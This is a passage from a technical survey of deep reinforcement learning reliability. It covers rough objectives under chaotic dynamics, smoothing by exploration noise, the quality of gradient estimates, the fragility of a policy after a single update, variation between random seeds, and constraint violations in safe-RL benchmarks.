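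If γ = 0.99, then −ln γ is 0.01005 and α is about 0.1. Making b a thousand times smaller delays the arrival at 1 by 69 steps. Discounting then multiplies the later costs by 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.5, so the change in return only halves, whereas on a smooth slope it would become a thousand times smaller. To make the change ten times smaller, b would have to be about nine billion times smaller. With γ = 0.9, the same system falls on the smooth side because −ln γ is 0.105, but a reward 22 steps away then counts for only a tenth of its value.

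The theorem limits how much the return can change, so it does not by itself prove that a gradient is missing. Wang and colleagues note that a constant cost satisfies every assumption and gives a flat objective. They show by example that the bound can be reached, and they expect roughness when γ is close to 1 and the cost differs between separated trajectories, as with quadratic costs. The one-dimensional system above is not chaotic, and its objective is this steep only at b = 0. Wang and colleagues conclude mainly from plots and numerical tests that the objectives of chaotic systems are rough almost everywhere.

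Training also uses finite episodes, for which the objective is smooth if the dynamics, reward and policy are, but that may not help much. In a 200-step episode of the same example, a tiny bias b changes the last discounted cost roughly 600 million times as much as the first, and this slope holds only while b is below a billionth. Deep-learning programs commonly store parameters as 32-bit numbers, which can't represent a change that small to a parameter near 1. Methods that differentiate through a predicted trajectory use this kind of slope, and Young and Pugeault cite work from 2018 by Parmas and colleagues in which such gradients exploded. REINFORCE does not differentiate the dynamics. DDPG relies on the slope of Q(s, a) with respect to the action. The same Hölder bound applies to Q, so the true slope may not exist either, but the critic network still provides one because it is smooth.

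### A test for roughness

Wang and colleagues test whether an objective is fractal by drawing many parameter vectors from a normal distribution around θ with standard deviation h and computing the variance of J across them. If J is Lipschitz, this variance shrinks at least as fast as h², so a plot of its logarithm against log h has a slope of about 2 or more. A slope below 2 indicates a Hölder exponent below 1.

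At γ = 0.9, the slope for an inverted pendulum was 1.98, close to the 2 expected for a smooth objective. The estimated α for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, was 0.43, and the slope for the one-legged hopper was far below 2. Wang and colleagues also plotted J along an estimated gradient direction. The curves for the acrobot and hopper grew rougher as γ increased and looked non-differentiable at γ = 0.99.

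All of these policies were random and untrained. The hopper's network weights had a standard deviation of 10, compared with 0.05 for the other two systems, and such large weights make a controller react abruptly. The experiments also approximated J by its first 1,000 terms, which turns it back into a finite-episode objective. The test can therefore show that J is rough at the scales sampled, but not that J has no derivative.

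### Smoothing by exploration noise

When a policy explores with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise and rewards are bounded, J has a gradient even if the dynamics are not smooth. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) proved this for a class of policies that includes the Gaussian ones, and showed that the gradient changes at most in proportion to the change in θ.

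Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, explain the smoothing by comparison with heat. With Gaussian noise around a mean action μ, the policy experiences the average

L(μ, σ²) = ∫ Q(s, a) N(a; μ, σ²) da

where N is the normal density. If μ is read as position and σ² as time, L obeys the heat equation. Along a metal bar with hot and cold stripes, narrow stripes fade first and broad ones last. Likewise, noise multiplies a ripple of wavelength ℓ in Q by exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²).

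The table applies this formula to a narrow ripple and a broad hill, with wavelengths chosen for illustration. The last column shows what happened when Wang and colleagues trained the hopper to stand, using five seeds at each of the same four noise levels.

| σ | Ripple (wavelength 0.1) remaining | Hill (wavelength 10) remaining | Hopper training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95% | 100% | failed |
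| 0.05 | 0.7% | 100% | succeeded |
| 0.5 | 0% | 95% | succeeded |
| 5 | 0% | 0.7% | failed |

The equivalence with heat flow holds for one state at a time, with Q fixed. During training, Q and the visited states change along with the policy.

Lowering σ is like running the heat flow backwards, and the ripples return. The backward heat equation is ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the smoothed profile can leave it with no solution. A training program doesn't have to reconstruct the rough objective from the smooth one, because it collects new episodes at each noise level. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that policy-gradient methods are themselves ill-posed as the noise goes to zero. The difficulty in training is that the sampled objective gets rougher as σ falls.

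With too much noise, training can move away from a good solution. In another of the 2024 experiments, training for a planar quadrotor (a drone with two propellers, moving in a vertical plane) started from an optimal linear controller, computed with LQR methods, and used σ = 0.1. The return fell after one round of training and never recovered. This system is not chaotic, but its propellers must push almost equally, so good controllers occupy a narrow spike in the return that the noise may average away. Another possible explanation is that the program rescaled every gradient to the same length, so each update moved the parameters by a full step even at an exact optimum, where the gradient estimate is pure noise.

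### The two costs of low noise

The 2024 paper argues that gradient noise grows with σ, and that an intermediate σ must therefore be best. The 1/σ² bounds that Han and Yang cite instead grow as σ shrinks. The two are compatible, because in the one-step example gradient noise rises at both very small and very large σ. At small σ, reducing exploration further makes the objective rougher and also makes the gradient estimate noisier.

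*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the common practice of training with a fixed noise level σ and then switching the noise off for use. Its bound on the number of episodes is proportional to the gradient noise multiplied by a measure of how sharply the objective can curve. Without smooth dynamics, each factor grows as 1/σ², so halving σ multiplies the bound by 16. With smooth dynamics, the curvature measure does not depend on σ, so halving σ only quadruples the bound. However, the possible loss of return from switching off the noise grows in proportion to σ.

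The analysis assumes that the noiseless return changes at most in proportion to changes in the actions, which is not true of a fractal objective. It also assumes that any local optimum is nearly as good as the best policy. The bound therefore describes the trade-off in well-behaved systems and may understate it in chaotic ones.

Either a rough objective or a noisy gradient estimate could explain the hopper's failure at σ = 0.005. Repeating the run with many more episodes per update could distinguish the two. If training still failed with an accurate gradient estimate, roughness would be the more likely cause.

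### How common are such tasks?

The exponents that Young and Pugeault measured give some idea. They trained three controllers per task with each of three algorithms: SAC, TD3 (a successor to DDPG) and Dreamer V3, which trains a policy on trajectories predicted by a learned model. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01005. Dreamer V3 exceeded it in all seven tasks:

| Task | λ with Dreamer V3 | α at γ = 0.99 |
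|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.67 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| Point mass | 0.033 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah run | 0.034 | 0.30 |
| Walker run | 0.135 | 0.07 |
| Walker walk | 0.161 | 0.06 |
| Walker stand | 0.169 | 0.06 |

SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents on the cart-pole and point-mass tasks and positive ones on the cheetah and walker tasks. So whether the same cart and pole are stable or chaotic can depend on the learned controller. Adding a penalty for diverging predictions to Dreamer V3 lowered λ in six of the seven tasks with little loss of reward, but λ stayed positive in all but one.

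Seven simulated tasks from one benchmark are not enough to estimate how often practical machines cross the threshold. All three algorithms produced controllers that performed well, so crossing it did not prevent learning. Training can also move the policy out of a rough region. In the 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues, the objective was fractal around the hopper's initial policy and smooth around the trained one.

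Later work supports this. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) argue in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that a fractal objective mainly makes returns harder for the critic to predict, because a small policy update can change the true returns faster than the critic's predictions adjust. When given at least 50 critic updates per policy update, their plain policy-gradient program matched PPO on hopper, walker and HalfCheetah tasks and beat it on the higher-dimensional Ant and Humanoid tasks, with five seeds per task. A basic gradient method can therefore work even on tasks that they consider fractal.

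*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) tested PPO on two chaotic maps that a controller can stabilize and two swirling flows that a weak swimmer has to steer through. PPO converged in about a fifth of the time two value-based methods took and reached the highest return in three of the four tasks. The paper attributes these results to the smoothing effect of random policies, but this explanation remains a conjecture because the experiments did not vary PPO's exploration noise.

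Rudd-Jones and colleagues also call fully deterministic chaos a special limiting case. Sensor errors and random disturbances blur the outcome of each action, which can smooth the average return as exploration noise does. Random starting states can do the same, even when the return from each start has no derivative. For example, if the return from start s were W(θ + s), with W bounded, continuous and nowhere differentiable, averaging over normally distributed starts would still give a smooth function of θ, by the same argument as for heat. This is a counterexample to the argument in the 2024 mollification paper that random starts can't smooth the average return because an average of returns without derivatives has no derivative either.

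An operator, however, sees individual episodes, not the average. Young and Pugeault varied the size of one small initial disturbance to a trained SAC walker and found that some sizes sharply reduced the total reward, although the controller did well on average. A chaotic controller's return can therefore vary widely between episodes even where the average return is smooth enough to train on.

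## Measurements inside training: gradient quality and the effect of one update

Theory gives the exact amount of gradient noise only for small systems, and it does not predict the effect of an update of ordinary size. Researchers can measure both for a neural-network controller by pausing a training run, saving the policy's parameters as a checkpoint, and testing the frozen policy. These tests would take far too much computation to repeat at every update.

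### Gradient estimates at ordinary sample sizes

Much of this work follows a method that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018). They trained PPO and TRPO on three simulated locomotion tasks, Humanoid, Hopper and Walker2d. Programs of the time commonly estimated each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs, or time steps. At frozen checkpoints, Ilyas and colleagues computed several estimates of this size from independent data and measured the cosine of the angle between them. They also measured the cosine between these estimates and a nearly exact gradient computed from up to 10 million pairs.

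Both cosines depend on the noise-to-signal ratio of the whole batch, r. When the estimate is unbiased and the network has many parameters, the cosine between an estimate and the true gradient is about 1 / √(1 + r), and the cosine between two estimates is about 1 / (1 + r).

Detecting bias requires comparing the gradient estimates with the reference gradient. Comparing the estimates with each other does not reveal bias, because a faulty critic can shift them all in the same wrong direction.

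Ilyas and colleagues found that, after the first few updates, gradient estimates from 2,000 pairs agreed poorly with one another and with the reference. Close agreement would have required far more data than programs used. *Task-optimal data-driven surrogate models for eNMPC via differentiable simulation and optimization* (2024), a process-control case study, reports an average pairwise cosine of 0.22 (r ≈ 3.5) across 100 PPO gradients at one fixed policy. A method that differentiates through the simulator reached 0.94 (r ≈ 0.06).

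Wei and colleagues made the most precise recent measurements, using reference gradients that had a cosine of at least 0.996 with the true gradient for their set of starting states. Their formula for the effect of batch size predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. We can therefore use it to estimate the cosine for 2,000 state-action pairs, the sample size that Ilyas and colleagues studied. In HalfCheetah with 200-step episodes, 2,000 pairs make ten episodes and the noise scale was 4,032, so an unbiased estimate would have a cosine of about 0.05 with the true gradient. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 1,340 episodes, or 270,000 pairs. An ordinary PPO program would probably do better, because Wei and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of each episode.

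A cosine of 0.05 still allows learning. For a short step of fixed length, the expected gain in return is proportional to the cosine, so this step gains a twentieth as much as one along the exact gradient. These small gains add up over thousands of updates. The HalfCheetah policy had 5,772 parameters, and a random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 0.013 with the gradient, as often negative as positive, so the effects of random steps would largely cancel.

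The shape of the training objective may also make noise less harmful. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) examined PPO and SAC on twelve tasks with ten seeds each. The objective curved strongly in only a few directions in parameter space, and an accurate gradient lay mostly within them. Noise from small samples pushed gradient estimates partly outside these directions. That noise may do little damage because the objective hardly curves there. However, the study measured the curvature of the training objective, which can differ from the return.

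### Better gradients and better runs

In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) found that training configurations with more accurate gradients did not tend to perform better, which suggests that noisy gradients were not the main obstacle. They trained PPO to control simulated robots through joint torques, target velocities or target positions. They ran each configuration with ten seeds and, at 20 checkpoints in every run, compared the usual gradient estimates, from 64 samples, with a reference estimate from 10 million.

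On Reacher, where a robot arm must reach a target, the configurations that performed better had less accurate gradients. The same was true of a walking task for the first 700,000 steps, after which the relationship reversed. Schneider and colleagues suggest that gradient accuracy and performance affect each other. A successful run approaches an optimum, where the signal vanishes as in the one-step example, so a low cosine late in training can be a sign of success.

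They also trained PPO on Reacher with 100,000 samples per gradient instead of 64, which reduces the standard deviation of the gradient noise about 40-fold. With position control and with velocity control, PPO learned in fewer updates and reached a better final return, but with torque control it still performed poorly. Noise was therefore limiting performance in the first two configurations, while the third had some other problem. The comparison was per update, and the low-noise runs used about 1,500 times as much data for each update. It also measured only average performance, so it does not show whether reducing noise makes results vary less between seeds.

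### Critics, surrogate objectives and cliffs

Ilyas and colleagues tested the critic in the same way. It predicted its own training targets well, but those targets depend partly on its earlier predictions. Its predictions were off by about 50% from the true values. Using the critic as a baseline reduced gradient noise compared with no baseline, though much less than an accurate value function did.

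Wang et al. (2025) argue that undertraining causes much of this error. On Hopper, PPO failed completely and the critic's errors were large when each update used the entire batch, which leaves the critic with few updates per iteration. Using the entire batch also reduces the number of policy updates, so this result is weaker evidence for their claim than their success with extra critic updates alone.

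TRPO and PPO maximize a ratio-weighted average of advantages, a surrogate objective that stands in for the return. Ilyas and colleagues plotted the surrogate and the real return along the direction of an update. The two agreed fairly well early in training, but later, at ordinary sample sizes, the surrogate could rise while the return fell. Schneider and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they evaluated both on 31-by-31 grids of policies around trained policies, with 200,000 samples per policy.

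Limiting the size of each update should reduce the damage from this mismatch, but researchers disagree about how much these limits explain PPO's success. Wang and colleagues found that standard PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch, regularly moved probability ratios outside the clipping band on Hopper. A version that made only one pass stayed inside the band but performed worse.

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) offer evidence that PPO's cautious updates do help. They estimated gradients from a million time steps and plotted how the return changed along each gradient direction. In many tasks they found cliffs, where the return stays level or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. A2C, a plain policy-gradient method with a critic, often stepped over these cliffs, while PPO mostly avoided them. Since the gradient estimates were accurate, the drops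 came not from noise but from moving too far in a direction that was correct at the starting point.

### One update, repeated a thousand times

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured what one ordinary update does to a controller. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Save the policy's parameters θ at a checkpoint.
2. Draw a batch of data at random and apply one update of the training algorithm, which gives new parameters θ′.
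3. Switch off exploration noise, run the new policy from a fixed starting state for up to 1,000 time steps, and record the return.
4. Go back to θ and repeat with another batch.

The collected returns form the post-update return distribution. The simulated dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is always the same, so any spread in the returns comes from the update.

Rahn and colleagues studied SAC, PPO and TD3 on four tasks in the Brax simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained each algorithm with 20 seeds, took ten checkpoints from every run, and made 1,000 separate updates from each of the 600 policies. To count failures, they defined the left-tail probability as the share of updates after which the return is less than half its most common value.

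For many policies this probability was above zero, and for the worst checkpoints it was roughly 10%, so about one routine update in ten would at least halve the return of a working controller. The method cannot rule out rare failures. If none of 1,000 updates fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a TD3 run of this length makes hundreds of thousands of policy updates.

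Policies with the same average return after an update could differ greatly in how much the return varied and how often it collapsed. For example, two SAC policies for Hopper had the same average, so a learning curve that plots only average return would not distinguish them. One hopped upright, sometimes more slowly than the other, and nearly every update left its return close to the average. The other had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but less stable, and its returns after an update had a long tail of low values.

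To see how the failures happen, Rahn and colleagues compared pairs of policies produced by different updates to the same TD3 checkpoint, one successful and one failing. In nearly every pair, both policies collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. In Walker2d it fell, which ended the episode. In HalfCheetah it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. The update had changed the actions slightly without making the gait worse overall, but at some point in the episode this was enough to cause the misstep.

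The fragility also appears under supervised-learning updates. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the actions of TD3 policies, then tested the copies by applying one more imitation update. On average, the copies had about the same left-tail probability as the originals. In HalfCheetah, more fragile originals produced more fragile copies (a correlation of 0.98), which suggests that the learned behaviour is itself precarious. In Walker2d, the correlation was only 0.22, so the behaviour explains little of the difference in fragility between policies, and the particular parameters matter more.

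The training method can also affect how much change a policy tolerates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) adds increasingly large random perturbations to a trained policy until a threshold share of 64 perturbed copies can no longer do the task. Evolution strategies train by trying out randomly perturbed copies of the parameters, and the resulting policies tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the threshold. The comparison covers simple control problems and grid worlds, not walking robots.

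A finished controller receives no more updates, so this fragility matters to its operator only if it comes with sensitivity to something else. A theorem by Lee and Yoon (2025), restated in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), shows that if the return hardly changes under any small change to the parameters, it also hardly changes under small disturbances to the actions. The theorem assumes that the policy is Gaussian with a fixed amount of noise and that small parameter changes can produce any small change in the actions. It does not prove that a policy which fails after some updates will also fail under small disturbances.

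These measurements all come from simulators, which can restore exactly the same state thousands of times. On a physical robot, the starting state would vary between trials, which would mix episode-to-episode variation into the result, and many trials would end in a fall.

### Paths between policies

A straight line in parameter space can connect a fragile policy to a stable one from the same run without a large drop in return. Rahn and colleagues took two TD3 policies with similar returns and parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and tested the policies αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ for α from 0 to 1. When both came from the same run, the return stayed roughly level along the line, even when at least 100,000 training steps separated them. The only change was that small steps made the return vary widely near one end of the line but not near the other. When the policies came from different runs, the line usually crossed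 a wide region of very low return. A larger test with 500 pairs of each kind per task gave the same result.

Rahn and colleagues conjecture that each run specializes in one family of behaviours. The barriers between runs are weak evidence for this, because renumbering a neural network's hidden units changes its parameters but not its output. Two networks that behave identically can therefore be far apart in parameter space, with useless networks on the line between them. The level paths within a run are more informative, because they show that training passes close to more stable policies of similar return without settling on them.

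To find such policies, Rahn and colleagues added a check to TD3. Before accepting an update, the program estimates the post-update return distributions of the current and proposed policies and averages the worst 10% of returns in each. If the proposed policy's average is too far below the current one's, the program rejects the update and restores the networks and replay buffer. The check does not use the left-tail probability because a policy that always performs badly has no left tail.

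TD3 with this check reduced the left-tail probability more within 40 gradient steps than TD3 without it, starting from at least ten policies per task. The check requires a large number of simulated episodes for each candidate update.

### Penalizing heavy tails

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, look for a cheaper way to stabilize PPO. They replace the usual critic, which predicts the average return, with a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution Z of possible returns. They then subtract a penalty from the advantage in proportion to the kurtosis of Z:

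kurtosis = E[(Z − E[Z])⁴] / (standard deviation of Z)⁴

Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme outcomes are more common. A second variant penalizes skewness, a measure of asymmetry.

They trained each method for 60 million time steps with ten seeds on the same four Brax tasks. The table gives the standard deviation of the post-update return distribution, averaged over seeds. The rejection column refers to the check by Rahn and colleagues. The first column of numbers refers to the correlation between the critic's values and the actual returns across 10,000 PPO updates.

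| Task | Critic–return correlation | PPO | Rejection | Distributional critic only | With kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by about 75% in Walker2d and Hopper and by 27% in Ant, but raised it by 56% in HalfCheetah. Final returns were comparable. The distributional critic alone did not consistently reduce the spread, and in Walker2d it made the spread much worse, so the reduction there came from the penalty.

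Jabs and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the critic tracks the return. When an update changes the return but the critic's values do not change with it, the next update relies on misleading advantages. A penalty on extreme outcomes should help in that case. In HalfCheetah, the critic already tracks the return fairly well, so the penalty only distorts the advantages.

The results fit this account loosely. The penalty did harm only on the one task with a high correlation, but Ant and Hopper have almost the same correlation and very different gains, and four tasks are too few to establish a relationship. The reported correlations compare individual values and returns at the final checkpoint, whereas the hypothesis is about whether the variance of the critic's values rises and falls with the variance of the returns over many post-update distributions.

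The penalty also cannot steer the policy away from risky states in the direct way Jabs and colleagues describe, because in their formula it depends only on the state. By the baseline identity, subtracting such a term leaves the average of a plain policy gradient unchanged. The penalty could still act through gradient noise or PPO's clipping. Since kurtosis is always positive, subtracting the penalty is equivalent to raising the baseline. In the bandit problems of Chung and colleagues, a higher baseline kept a policy from committing too early, but whether that happens here is untested. A run with a constant penalty of the same average size would help separate the two explanations.

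### From one update to the spread between runs

A finished controller is the result of one last update, so its return is a single draw from the post-update return distribution of the policy just before it. This gives an exact relation between fragility and run-to-run variation. If G is the return after the last update, measured from a fixed start, and θ is the policy before that update, then across seeds

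Var(G) = E[Var(G | θ)] + Var(E[G | θ])

The first term is the average variance of the post-update return distribution. It sets a lower limit on run-to-run variation, and in some tasks that limit is high. One more PPO update in each of Jabs and colleagues' Walker2d runs would by itself have given the returns a standard deviation of about 800 or more across seeds. Testing several late checkpoints and keeping the best would avoid many of the bad draws.

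The second term is the spread between runs that built up before the last update, and probing a single run cannot measure it. It can be large even when every run ends at a stable policy, for example if half learn to walk and half learn to stand still. The kurtosis penalty reduced the first term in three of the four tasks, but this alone does not show that it made the ten runs more alike.

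## Repeated training: how much results differ between random seeds

To measure how much the results of independent runs differ, an experimenter has to repeat the whole training procedure many times, changing only the random seed.

### Early reports

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with the best settings they had found. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve. The two curves differed so much that a t-test, which tests for a difference between two averages, gave p = 0.0016. From the curves alone, a reader could have taken them for two different algorithms. Henderson and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, soon presented the same comparison with the same p-value. On Hopper, a similar split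 gave no significant difference (p = 0.18). DDPG was unstable on both tasks even after tuning.

The p-value itself deserves little weight. All ten runs came from one procedure, so there was no real difference to detect, and a valid test would give a p-value this low in only about one random split in 625. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided split has a probability of 1 in 126, or 0.008. A t-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes that scores are normally distributed, which later data contradict. The experiment does show that two averages of five runs can be far apart when only the seeds differ.

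At the time, some researchers averaged results over fewer than five runs, and some reported only their best few runs. The code library that Islam and colleagues used even included a tool for finding the best seed.

Henderson and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on human choices. The table gives the average return and its standard error over five seeds after two million time steps. The TRPO implementations all used the same nominal settings.

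| Algorithm and variant | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, hidden layers of 64 and 64 units | 2,790 ± 62 | 2,201 ± 323 |
| PPO, hidden layers of 400 and 300 units | 61 ± 33 | −1,180 ± 444 |
| TRPO, original program | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| TRPO, rllab library | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines library | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

PPO failed completely on Hopper with the larger policy network. The average update changed the policy about 34 times as much as with the smaller network, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The experiment varied one setting at a time, so the learning rate and clipping range were not adjusted for the larger network, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that it may need different ones. Larger networks don't always do worse, since Islam and colleagues got their best results for TRPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah with this same larger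 size.

The score of 61 has a standard error of 33, which is among the smallest in the table. All five runs had similar scores, but they all failed, so a small spread between seeds is evidence of a reliable method only if the scores are also good.

Five runs were often too few to rank algorithms reliably. On Walker2d, ACKTR, another policy-gradient algorithm, had an average return 44% higher than DDPG's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −81% to +112%. Returns could also be misleading when different seeds gave similar results. In a simulated swimming task, a controller could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, so its learning curve rose although it never learned to swim.

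### A hundred runs per task

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the largest study of this question, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks, a total of 11,800 runs. Forty-eight of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark in which every episode scores between 0 and 1,000. They also trained TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 on these 48 tasks. Both algorithms learn a model of the dynamics and use it to choose actions by planning a few steps ahead.

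Their measure of spread compares a nearly worst run with a nearly best one:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

If the fifth-worst of 100 runs scores 300 and the fifth-best scores 800 on a scale of 1,000, the spread is about 50%. A run's score is its average return over all training episodes, so a run that learns slowly scores lower even if it ends with an equally good controller. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore also report the spread over the last 100,000 steps.

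| Algorithm | Steps per run | Spread, whole run | Spread, last 100,000 steps | Tasks where even good runs scored below 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 33% | 26 of 48 |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% | 25% | 24 of 48 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% | 11% | 17 of 48 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% | 17% | 19 of 48 |

The spreads are averages over 21 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other 27 because, on each of them, at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200. When nearly every run fails, the scores are all close to zero, so the spread is small, as with PPO's large network on Hopper.

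PPO and SAC have a wider spread between seeds at the end of training than over the whole run, so differences in learning speed cannot explain all of it. Luck in individual episodes cannot explain all of it either, because the last 100,000 steps contain about 100 full-length episodes. These scores come from training, with exploration noise on and the policy changing between episodes, so testing the finished controllers without the noise could give somewhat different figures.

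The spread between seeds varied greatly by task. On one task, where a simulated walker has to stand up, PPO runs scored from about 200 to 900 points, while the scores of both planning algorithms varied very little.

The comparison does not show why TD-MPC varied least. The four algorithms had different budgets, network sizes and learning rates. TD-MPC used a twentieth of PPO's steps and still reached higher median scores, so more data alone does not make runs agree. Planning is not a sufficient explanation either, because TD-MPC2 also plans and its spread was close to SAC's. In addition, the PPO runs collected data from one simulated robot at a time. Many programs now use thousands in parallel, and the 29% may not apply to them. (The same study found that certain normalization layers in the networks narrow PPO's spread but not SAC's.)

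Two value-based algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, had spreads of 17% and 14% on five Atari games, again with 100 seeds each. Neither algorithm estimates a policy gradient, so noise in that estimate can't be the only cause of run-to-run variation in deep reinforcement learning. It may still be an important cause in control tasks.

Supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, gave much more consistent results. Across 100 runs each on standard tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and classifying small photographs, the spread was at most 5% and no run collapsed. These networks also start from random weights and train on shuffled data, so those two sources of randomness don't necessarily make results vary widely. In reinforcement learning, early differences between runs also change the data they collect. The comparison is only suggestive, because the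 tasks, networks and scoring scales differ, and image classifiers of this kind are easy to train.

### Runs that fail as a group

In the 2026 study, Tanaka and Mahmood applied a standard test of normality to the scores from each pairing of a task with PPO or SAC. Only about 32% of the distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. Many of the others had a long tail on one side, and some had two separate peaks.

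The scores form two peaks most clearly for PPO on pendulum swing-up, a task that involves swinging a hanging pendulum up and balancing it. Of 100 runs with the same program and settings, about 30% failed, with scores bunched near zero, while most of the others learned the task.

Two peaks suggest that the runs settled into different behaviours rather than varying randomly around a common result. In the bandit problems of Chung and colleagues, some runs also settled permanently on an inferior action. A histogram cannot show that the pendulum runs did the same, because a group of them might have needed more than ten million steps to find the upright position.

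### What a fixed seed reproduces

If the seed fixes every random choice, two runs with the same seed should produce the same controller. *GzDRL* tested this on a simulated drone that had to hover. It trained PPO five times with one seed and five times with different seeds, for 500,000 steps per run, and evaluated every saved policy on the same 20 episodes.

| | Average final return | Standard deviation | Saved policies identical across runs |
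|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed | 18.43 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Different seeds | 18.08 | 1.27 | 0% |

All ten runs used the same environment seed, with random changes to the drone's physical properties turned off, so the scatter in the second row comes only from the learning program. The standard deviation is 7% of the average return, and training worked reasonably well with every seed. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the returns are normally distributed, the true value could be between about 0.8 and 3.6.

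Exact repetition in the Gazebo simulator required a special design. Programs that train controllers usually exchange messages with Gazebo through separate communication software, and the simulator does not wait for them. Depending on how busy the computer is, an action may take effect one physics step after the observation it was based on, or several. In 100 repetitions of an identical flight, this usual arrangement produced trajectories that drifted apart. *GzDRL*, which runs the policy and the physics in a single process and strictly alternates between them, produced practically identical trajectories. It guarantees repeatability for measured states such as position and velocity, but not for camera images.

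Hardware can cause differences too. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it equals 1 if the subtraction comes first. Graphics processors split large sums among thousands of threads, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Two runs with the same seed can then differ in the last digit of a gradient. Changing the type of processor or the version of a software library can have the same effect.

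Such differences can grow large. If the controlled system doubles small deviations every seven steps, as in the earlier example of a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1, a difference in the seventh decimal place grows to order one in about 160 steps. From then on the two programs encounter different states and train on different data, so the same seed on another machine may amount to a new random draw.

A fixed seed is useful for finding programming errors and checking a published result. Repeating training with the same seed provides no further evidence about reliability, because five identical runs contain no more information about other seeds than one run.

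### Constraint violations

A program can get a high average return while behaving dangerously. In safe-learning benchmarks, the simulator therefore reports a cost, such as one for each collision, separately from the reward, and the program has to keep the average cost per episode below a budget. A common method, PPO-Lagrangian, multiplies the cost by an adjustable penalty and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the penalty while the average cost is over the budget and lowers it when the average cost is under.

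Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, report results for every seed. They used PPO-Lagrangian to train cars in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with a cost budget of 25 per episode, and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. On the hardest setting, they trained ten controllers and tested each on the same 50 traffic scenarios. The shares of episodes that ended in catastrophe, in increasing order, were

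14%, 22%, 24%, 26%, 26%, 32%, 34%, 34%, 44% and 60%.

The average rate is 31.6%. The worst controller's rate was nearly twice that and more than four times the best controller's. Some of this spread could come from the small number of test episodes, since testing each controller on 50 independent episodes would alone produce a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points at these rates. Subtracting that variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 11 points between training runs, so most of the spread comes from training.

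None of the ten controllers met the budget in these tests. Their average cost was 150 per episode, compared with 41 at the end of training. Training used random traffic and randomized actions, while the tests used fixed traffic and no exploration noise, so the cost recorded during training may be a poor guide to the finished controller's cost.

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether a bonus based on camera images makes the cars safer. The bonus comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. With the bonus, the catastrophe rate on the hardest setting fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, a drop of 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 21.8). But a second set of five runs with the bonus and the same effective settings had a rate of 27.6%. Even for the four seeds that appeared in both sets, the rate differed between the sets by 11.5 points, almost as much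 as the apparent benefit of the bonus.

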